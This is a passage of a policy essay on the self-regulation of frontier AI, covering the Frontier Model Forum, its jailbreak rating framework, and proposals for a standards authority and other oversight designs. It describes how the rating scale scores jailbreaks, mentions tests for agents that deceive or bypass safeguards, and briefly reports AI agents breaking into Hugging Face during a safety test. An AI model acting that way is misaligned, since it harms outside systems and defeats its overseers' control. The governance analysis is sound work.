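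Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its announcements up to September 2026, shows no new members since. In June 2026, its executive director named the same six firms in testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Many developers are not members of the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that have published safety frameworks: the Forum's six members, plus xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Mistral AI is not a member, nor is any Chinese developer. A text that all six members accept therefore does not cover some of the companies whose models could cause the same harm.

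xAI is not a member of the Forum, but the Forum's definition of a frontier model probably does not exclude it. A model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been on wide release for at least 12 months. A company whose best model in January 2027 beat every model widely released by January 2026 would qualify, even if several newer models were better.

### Admission, directors and money

An applicant must also have a track record of safety and intend to contribute to the Forum's work. To meet these criteria, according to the Forum's *Membership* page in 2024, a company had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. It also had to support outside research, take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

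These conditions are stricter than those of Responsible Care, which covered every member of the chemical industry's trade association. Screening applicants should keep out some companies that want to join only for the reputation. But the page described only what a company had to show when it applied, and mentioned no later inspections or procedure for expelling a member that got worse. Existing members presumably also make the final decision on whether a competitor's safety record is good enough, and Pitofsky warned about giving companies that kind of power over their rivals.

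The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each member firm. Four of them, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, work in policy or global affairs. They probably know very well what their employers would accept, but judging whether a particular safety test works is a different skill. The Forum gets that technical expertise from working groups, in which members' specialists meet outside experts.

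The Forum is funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and between 55% and 61% of its spending went to programmes. An equal split of the 2025 total among the six firms would be $500,000 each, which is very little for companies of this size. The annual report gives no staff numbers, but this budget can only pay for a small team, so members' own employees must supply much of the technical work.

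A member of the Forum can leave once its commitment ends, whereas a company that owes FASB's fee cannot withhold it. A three-year commitment would end in May 2027 for Amazon and Meta. Losing one member could cost the Forum about a sixth of its income, which gives its staff a reason to avoid texts that any member strongly dislikes. The members therefore hold three of the five levers of control over a board (appointments, seats and funding), and no outside body can overrule them.

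### The promised advisory board

The founders originally planned for more outside advice. In its founding announcement, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 the Forum still promised on its *Our mission* page a global advisory board that would include academics and civil society.

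By September 2026, the sentence about an advisory board had disappeared from the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page. The Forum's annual report names no advisers, and its list of announcements doesn't mention the board's creation. The Forum seems never to have set up the board, more than three years after promising it.

Outsiders on an advisory board could have seen the Forum's plans early and objected in public if the directors ignored their advice, even though they would not have had a vote. The payment card brands also kept the decisions for themselves, but they at least gave their security council a board of advisors.

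The Forum does consult outsiders in other ways. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page describes help from researchers, policymakers and other organisations with experience of safety frameworks. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page says experts will review everything before publication, because a careless paper could help attackers. This advice may be very good, but the Forum chooses whom to ask and doesn't have to explain why it rejected a suggestion.

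### Reports on safety frameworks

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The briefs cover subjects such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the security of AI agents. The technical reports are all about safety frameworks.

According to one of these Frontier Model Forum reports, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, around the same time as the research organisation METR published a guide to the idea. Since then the Forum has tried to describe what a good framework contains, from choosing capability thresholds to adding safeguards when a model reaches one.

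The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies these steps to cyber attacks. Every member has named advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework, but the report acknowledges that setting thresholds and evaluating models against them can be difficult. Members share an outline, but each sets its own thresholds for deciding whether it can release a model, and the cyber thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ.

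The Forum has also been open about how much is missing. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists unresolved problems, including choosing a baseline for comparison, standardising capability tests and proving that safeguards work. It adds that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for a model's benefits requires "inclusive public discourse". This is a sensible position for an industry body, but it fits badly with a board that has no public representatives.

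The members have come closest to a shared threshold in biology. A brief from May 2025 describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. Both are useful starting points, but the Forum says it is offering "initial guidance" on the threshold and "preliminary thinking" on the reporting tiers. An outside auditor would need more precise texts to conclude that a company had failed to meet them.

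### The information-sharing agreement

Members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information that they would normally keep from competitors. It covers three kinds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other flaws in a model's safeguards
- threats, such as evidence that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model
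- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyber attacks

If Microsoft finds a flaw that also affects other companies' models, it can confidentially warn the other Forum members so they can fix it before criminals discover it. Each company benefits from receiving such warnings and usually loses little by sending one. Information about a dangerous new capability is harder to share, because it could reveal to competitors how far an unreleased model has advanced.

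In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. It had set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, and planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

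The Forum says the exchange has supported firms' efforts to make their models safer. This is its most direct claim to have affected conduct, but it doesn't say how many warnings members sent or give an example of a safeguard that a company changed because of one. Confidentiality prevents it from publishing the flaws themselves. It could still publish aggregate figures each year, such as how many warnings members sent and how long recipients took to act.

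The Forum keeps this exchange separate from legal incident reports. In its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it said that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. It advised against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis.

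The separation makes sense because companies would share less if every warning could start an investigation. But it could also leave governments unaware of a near miss that five competitors know about. Reporting rules in California and the EU already exclude some near misses, so the Forum's private channel may hold some of the best evidence about them.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative started in late 2023. The fund's supporters were the Forum's four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and philanthropist. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants. In the second, in November 2025, it awarded just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects including biosecurity, cyber security and the evaluation of AI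 agents.

One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs, and is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing models on bacterial threats, but when the annual report came out, it was still waiting for a security review before publishing them. Outsiders can use tests like these on any company's model, including models from developers that never joined the Forum.

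The fund has become less independent of the Forum. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over. Six developers run the Forum, which now manages grants to people who study the dangers of those developers' models. A researcher hoping for another grant may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a member. The philanthropic money reduces this worry a little, and an outside panel with the final say on grants would reduce it much more.

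### Comments to governments and a wider standard

The Forum says it does not lobby, although it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the legal form that American trade associations use. Between September 2024 and March 2026, it published five responses to governments' requests for advice. The first, *FMF Response to Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Models, NIST Report 800-1* (2024), welcomed draft guidance on preventing misuse. Others dealt with biological models, the national AI Action Plan and the security of agents.

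The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) advised NIST on an early outline of a standard for testing and evaluating AI, drawing on the expertise of the Forum's members and the consensus they had reached in their own technical reports. NIST passes such early texts to private standards bodies, so wording that six companies agreed on could become a wider committee's starting point. NIST also takes comments from others, but few can offer a position agreed on by most of the leading American developers.

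A project that began in 2026 could give outsiders much more influence. INCITS, an American standards body for information technology, is developing INCITS 594, a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. Because ANSI accredits INCITS, the project has to follow ANSI's rules on balance, appeals and written replies to objections.

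To the Forum's credit, Meserole has publicly supported the project. An industry group can be a good place for developers to document their existing practices, as long as others later get to vote on whether those practices are enough. Much will depend on whether those others take part, and on how far the committee is willing to depart from the companies' drafts.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

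The Forum came closer to writing a standard itself in November 2026, when it released version 1.0 of a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous abilities. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common scale, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems before serious ones.

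An assessor scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what 0 and 3 mean on each scale.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable of cyber attacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
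| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to guide the model | A novice can carry out an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure how severe a jailbreak is, and the last two measure how likely someone is to use it. Together they produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the others.

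A simple total of the scores would be misleading. Suppose one jailbreak is easy to find and use and works for many tasks, but gives attackers nothing new. It scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three measures, for a total of 9. A second scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope and 1 on each of the other two, for a total of 7. The first has the higher total but adds almost no danger, and under the Forum's rule it can't rank above the second. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain, but through their usual policies and security ratings.

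The baseline for capability gain changes over time, so the same jailbreak scores lower as attackers get better tools. This makes sense for someone deciding which problem to fix first. But those tools include other companies' models with weaker safeguards, so if one developer releases a powerful model with almost no protection, jailbreaks of everyone else's models will score lower. The scale measures how much harm a particular jailbreak adds, so a developer should not use falling scores as evidence that its safeguards have improved.

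#### Who wrote it and who can change it

The Forum's staff and security experts from member companies wrote the framework, according to Sarah Heck of Anthropic. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised it in the Forum's announcement. Meta was the only member not quoted in support. That may be an accident, but Meta has also stayed out of other joint efforts, so it may not use the scale.

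Anyone can send comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review them "in consultation with our members" and decide what to include in the next version. This is real external input, but it is weaker than what ANSI's rules protect, because a critic has no right to a written answer or an appeal.

The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. It advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime, Tom's Hardware reports. These are the right tests, because assessors could easily interpret words such as "novice" and "little effort" differently. Agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records had a similar problem, disagreeing mainly because they measured the same things differently.

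Assessors from outside the member firms should take part in the tests. A developer may be tempted to underrate the severity of jailbreaks of its own model, since a critical rating would be embarrassing. The Forum could check for this by asking each company to rate jailbreaks of its own and its competitors' models, then comparing the ratings with those of independent assessors.

#### Rival scales

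Anthropic had published its own draft scale for jailbreak severity in July 2026, after the temporary withdrawal of its Claude Fable 5 model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes the withdrawal to export controls and compares the proposal with the severity scores that security teams have long used for software flaws. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to discuss a jailbreak's risks in consistent terms, which is hard to do in a crisis if each side defines "severe" differently.

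Anthropic's draft closely resembles the Forum's framework, with four nearly identical measures and the same kind of moving baseline. Unlike the Forum's framework, it adds the scores to reach a provisional level from 0 to 4, which assessors can raise but never lower. They might raise it for a jailbreak that exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely worked. Anthropic also intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

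Many other companies and evaluators have their own rating systems. For example, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* weights its factors differently. As long as several scales are in use, one company's "high" could mean the same as another's "medium".

The Forum has a reasonable chance of merging at least its members' scales because the members, like the payment card brands, are few and probably already use similar methods. Anthropic publicly supports the joint framework. Organisations outside the Forum have less reason to switch, especially if they think the members will control every later version.

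Even with a common rating, each company would decide how to respond. The Forum's announcement sets no deadline for fixing a critical jailbreak and doesn't require a company to tell anyone about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to developers. The Forum could help by agreeing on a reporting channel and legal protection for researchers, then tying its ratings to deadlines for replying to reports and fixing jailbreaks.

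### Common texts and changed conduct

Members' buy-in is strong in two of the three senses, since they help write the Forum's texts and publicly support most of them. It is much harder to tell whether membership has changed how they build and release models.

The safety frameworks published by members are weak evidence of the Forum's influence. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum pointed to the 12 developers with published frameworks as a sign of growing consensus, but METR's later list includes companies outside the Forum. Many developers had promised to publish frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. California, New York and the EU have since added legal reasons to publish them. The Forum probably helped companies write better frameworks, but most of its members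 might well have published something without it.

The quality of the frameworks is also uneven. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions, but that these still "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The index does not credit the improvement to any particular body, but notes that deadlines in American and European law were approaching. Those deadlines are a more likely cause than the Forum, because xAI also improved its framework and was not a member.

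In outside tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI found large differences in how well the safeguards of four leading models resisted misuse. Shared guidance had evidently not produced equally strong protection by July 2026, though the weaker safeguards might have been worse without it.

The information-sharing agreement is better evidence that companies have changed their conduct. Competitors now exchange warnings through a formal channel that did not exist before March 2025, and some of those warnings probably led to fixes. The Forum could make this case much stronger by publishing a few past examples, with the technical details removed, of a company changing a safeguard after receiving a warning.

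A study like King and Lenox's would be difficult here even with good data, because the Forum has only six members, four of which joined on the first day, and they differ from other developers in size, resources and legal exposure. Researchers could learn more by comparing each company's behavior before and after the agreement, for example how long it took to fix a shared flaw.

### The case against the Forum and its replies

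Critics of self-regulation would first point to the lack of penalties. The Forum has never announced that it disciplined or expelled a member, and its texts contain few requirements precise enough for a violation to be clear. The nuclear operators' institute also relied on peer pressure, but it had the backing of inspectors, an insurer and a federal regulator, none of which the Forum has.

The Forum's leaders have never claimed that it is a regulator. In his December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole judges it by its three mandates and credits it with a key role in pioneering safety frameworks, the most comprehensive guidance on using them, more than $10 million for research and a first-of-its-kind agreement to share information. Most of these claims are fair, and an organisation that punished its members would probably hear fewer of their secrets. But the claims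 are all about what the Forum produced, and the letter gives no example of a developer that delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of the Forum's work.

The lack of outside votes is harder to defend. The Forum can point to the experts it consults, the comments it invites and its support for INCITS 594, but only INCITS 594 could let outsiders block a text the companies like. The Forum could also set up the advisory board it originally planned, which would cost little and wouldn't require the directors to give up any power.

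A more serious charge is that a body like this protects developers from regulation, because legislators see companies cooperating and decide to wait. Proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, address this danger, although they aren't directed at the Forum. ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each large developer's published framework to minimum standards, so that companies no longer decide alone how demanding their frameworks should be.

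Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that he would not advocate or lobby for specific policies, but in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of "standing up new institutions from scratch". This is policy advice, though it may not be lobbying in the legal sense, and it favours the arrangement the Forum's members already control. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which would help any information-sharing channel, including one run by the government.

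Still, there is little evidence that the Forum shields its members from regulation. Meserole's advice was about exchanging information and included no objection to safety laws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published proposals for federal legislation, according to ARI. Laws in California, New York and Europe also rely on safety frameworks, so the Forum may have made its members easier to regulate by helping to develop the idea. But these laws let developers write their own thresholds, which is the part of the idea that suits them best.

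Meserole also argued that the Forum had prepared for today's cyber capabilities before they arrived. He told the subcommittee that those capabilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone, but that policymakers had been relatively unaware of the trend. If so, the Forum is partly responsible, since informing governments had been part of its mandate for nearly three years. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now planning a separate standards authority, which suggests that they want more than the Forum can offer.

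## The proposals for a frontier AI standards authority

The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning began as a proposal for a body under federal oversight. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published it on 14 July 2026. About ten weeks later, the White House had failed to agree on it, and the three companies were preparing to go ahead without the government.

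### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He didn't say who would appoint them or whether outsiders would hold a majority, so the board could be independent of industry or controlled by it, with a few respected outsiders as members.

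Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would need to hire expensive researchers and pay for a lot of computing power. Hassabis didn't specify whether companies would have to pay a fee, as they do to FASB and FINRA, or would make contributions they could stop.

The body would write the test procedures and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological threats and signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every three months at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

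At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy the model in the United States. Hassabis didn't say who would decide whether the review was effective. A private body can't bar models from the market on its own, so Congress or an agency would have to make the review mandatory. While it was voluntary, a developer that expected to fail could skip it.

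A model would count as frontier if it reached certain scores on benchmarks chosen by the body. EU and Californian law instead set thresholds for the computing power used in training. Benchmarks are better at catching a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but someone has to run them before anyone knows whether the model is covered.

The body would also update the scores to keep pace with progress, which could exempt models that are still dangerous. Suppose a model that can break into a mid-sized company's network counts as frontier in 2027. If the threshold has moved past that ability by 2029, a new developer could release an equally capable model without any review. This would be reasonable if companies' defences had improved enough by then, but someone would have to check whether they had.

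The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and exempt everything below the threshold. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis's review would miss some of the danger because it would not begin until the last 30 days before release, and developers run powerful models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. AI agents can do harm during testing. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

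### How the White House plan stalled

The Trump administration was already divided over AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, persuaded him in May to scrap an order that would have put models through an extended government review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were unhappy about this, and Trump later signed a slimmer version.

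Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal, developed with Bessent's involvement. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August they presented the idea to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

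Trump spoke to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 17 August. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost* relays two accounts of the call from a Politico report. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position, but suggested that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light approach to regulation. If the second account is right, Zuckerberg understood that choosing a board's members can be a way to control it without changing its formal powers.

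Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk also raised objections with Trump. The three executives worried about who would be chosen for the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Hindustan Times reports. Musk had publicly praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Huang sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose money from a slowdown, but the executives' question about appointments was fair, and Hassabis had not answered it.

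By early September, officials were considering either a FINRA-style body or a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Trump did not agree to set up the FINRA-style body.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had meanwhile been discussing an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on developers to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September.

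On 24 September The Information described the plan in more detail. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, adds that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. The account lists four planned tasks:

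- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The companies' working group has discussed several people for chief executive or chair, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; and David Friedberg, an investor. Beth Barnes, who runs the research organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, are possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

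Christiano would bring a lot of technical knowledge, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI centre. FASB would expect a new member to give up posts like these. The companies may not need such a strict rule for an adviser, but they would need one for anyone who votes on the standards.

The working group had not settled who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. Some members thought the government's centre had too few resources for the testing that frontier models now need, and wanted the authority to supplement it. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers either. A document explaining how to carry out a promise is useful to an auditor, but it won't do much about a company that breaks the promise and accepts the bad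 publicity.

By early December 2026, neither the companies nor any major news organisation appeared to have reported that the authority had launched. On 3 December, signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore probably choose their auditors before the authority can accredit any.

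### The plan compared with FINRA

The table compares FINRA, Hassabis's proposal and the companies' plan on the five levers of control.

| Lever | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Member firms elect some governors; the board appoints the rest | Not specified | Not specified; the companies' working group is discussing the top jobs |
| Who sits | Ten industry governors, 11 public governors and the chief executive | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others | No board announced |
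| Who pays | Member firms, through compulsory fees; also fines | Mostly industry | Not announced; presumably the founders at first |
| Who must be heard | Anyone who comments when the SEC publishes a proposal | Frontier developers, while the body designs its first tests | Nobody, so far |
| Who can overrule | The SEC, the courts and Congress | A federal overseer that Hassabis did not name | No government supervisor; courts and Congress, through ordinary law |

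FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, few of which could threaten its budget by leaving. If three founders funded the authority equally, losing any one of them would cut its income by a third. FINRA also reserves seats for small firms, whereas the authority's founders are all among the world's largest developers.

FINRA also does a different job, mainly checking how firms behave. As Antena 3 points out, it has little to do with approving new investment products. A body that reviewed each model before release would be more like a credit-rating agency, whose clients are waiting for a good rating so they can start selling.

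Without a government supervisor, the authority would lack several things that make FINRA work. Brokers have to join FINRA if they want to sell to the public, but Meta or xAI could ignore the authority without legal consequences. A smaller developer that thought a test was unfair would have no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to. Nobody would have to publish draft rules and consider comments on them before they took effect. The authority might also struggle to test for dangers that the government knows about only from classified sources.

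Even a supervised body would face a new security problem. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would hold many such secrets, and foreign spies would try to steal them.

Working without the government has some advantages. A private body that only publishes voluntary standards avoids most of the constitutional challenges that FINRA faces, and it is harder for a president to influence.

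Those advantages may not last if the authority gains real power. In 1934, Congress let the stock exchanges mostly govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in, according to the Cato Institute. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the SEC's powers to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and punishments. If customers or regulators began to insist on the AI authority's approval, similar demands for supervision would follow.

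### The government's AI centre

The government centre now called CAISSI is the obvious candidate to supervise the authority, or at least to check its work, but it is poorly funded and its leadership has been unstable. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

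The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will influence its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

Secret findings are a poor check on a private authority, even if accurate, because outsiders can't compare them with what the authority has published. If the centre found a model dangerous and the authority's testers had passed it, the public might never learn of the disagreement.

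The companies can also hire independent evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. A weak public centre makes the authority more useful, since somebody has to organise the testing, but it also means that fewer people would notice if the authority organised it badly.

### A public agency that can block a release

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the day the agency opens. The law would cover every frontier developer, including those that would never join a voluntary body. An agency could also demand documents, inspect a laboratory and punish a company that lied.

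The history of self-regulation gives this idea considerable support. Peer pressure worked much better on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after the federal regulator closed it. FINRA's predecessor failed to police the dealers on its own stock market until the SEC stepped in. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele argued in September 2026 that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. These cases are consistent with his view, but they also show that an industry body can do useful work under a strong regulator.

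The main difficulty is that nearly every federal agency now answers to the president. An agency that can block a dangerous model can also block one from a company the president dislikes, or too easily approve one from a friend's company. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk took their objections directly to Trump, so an agency under him would be open to the same lobbying. Congress would also have to create the agency, and the government would have to staff it, though it already has trouble keeping a director for a $10 million centre.

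Anthropic can help plan a private authority without contradicting its chief executive's call for a public one, since the private one could start sooner. But Congress may lose interest in a public agency once it sees the private authority operating.

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and those that refused could lose access to frontier models and markets. This could discourage developers from moving to a country with weak rules. But many governments would have to accept American leadership, and the threat would have little effect on a country that already has its own strong models.

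### Keeping industry money out of the specifications

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work among separately funded organisations. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser and Duffy works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. In their design, one organisation writes the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and takes no money from AI companies. The companies pay for shared testing equipment and software, which a body such as MLCommons could maintain. Public-interest institutions run the evaluations. RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, might do this together with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

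The companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to giving testers access to their models, including models they use only internally. A company could not keep paying while quietly denying that access. Access to internal models would also fill the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in reviewing models just before release.

Enough neutral funding may be hard to find, but writing specifications costs much less than testing large models. The Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue was $3 million in 2025, which a few foundations or a modest government grant could match. Foundations can have their own ties to AI companies, so they would need conflict-of-interest rules too.

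Evidence from accounting suggests that a complete ban on industry money is stricter than necessary. Companies fund FASB through a compulsory fee, and Congress has weakened the board's independence more than the fee has. A fee that every frontier developer had to pay might protect the specifications almost as well as a ban. Only a law could make such a fee compulsory, though, so a ban is more useful until then.

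Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want a body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, because models change after the test. This makes sense, but it has the usual weakness of management standards, which is that following a process doesn't guarantee a good result. The evaluators would therefore have to keep testing the models as well.

Gadinis proposes an independent board modelled on international accounting. Regulators could not overturn the board's decisions, which would protect the standards from the White House. The reports about CAISSI make that protection look more valuable. But international accounting standards matter because many countries require companies to use them, and an AI board would have to persuade governments to require its standards too.

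### Competing licensed verifiers

A single authority might choose poor tests and keep them for years. *Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes several private regulators. Governments would license them and require AI companies to buy the services of one. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents these markets as a way to generate and apply rules, alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents.

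Licensing private regulators is meant to solve two problems. The first is that legislators find it hard to turn general legal duties into technical requirements quickly, which private regulators could do for them. The second is that if industry writes all the technical standards, private companies end up deciding questions of value that elected governments should decide. With licensing, the government could set the results it wanted and leave the regulators to compete over how to achieve them.

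The danger is forum shopping, since a company would naturally look for the easiest regulator. Suppose a regulator has four clients that each bring in $10 million of profit a year. By relaxing its tests it could win a fifth, but it would lose its licence and earn nothing that year if the government found out. Let p be the chance of that. Relaxing the tests pays if

50(1 − p) > 40

or whenever p is below 20%. The government therefore needs to catch lenient regulators at least one time in five. Serious AI accidents are rare, so it can't wait for them to reveal the bad regulators. It would have to retest some of the models itself, which requires a public centre in much better shape than CAISSI.

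Cato suggests a related design, in which private evaluation bodies specialise by type of risk. A body for cyber risks would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISSI would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard for all evaluators. Decisions with serious consequences, such as blocking a release, would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after the agency reviewed them.

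This would give each body a supervisor that knows the subject. It also deals sensibly with the constitutional problem, because private bodies would do the research and testing while public officials used the coercive powers. But a frontier model can be dangerous in several ways, so its developer would have to go through several reviews. No existing agency is responsible for loss of control over a model in the way that the health department is responsible for disease. Cato itself warns that companies might try to fall under whichever body looked most lenient.

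### Leaving each company responsible

Zuckerberg's alternative is for each company to answer for its own models. Companies would keep their own tests, and nobody would have to trust a committee of competitors. The whole industry would not be relying on a single test that might be flawed. When something went wrong, it would be clear who was to blame. Sacks has defended a similar position, saying that existing laws on product liability and fraud are mostly enough and that companies are responsible for keeping control of their products.

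Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and a shared standard could weaken that reason if a company could escape blame by pointing to a certificate. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victims may be unable to prove which model caused it. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability offers less protection against larger disasters.

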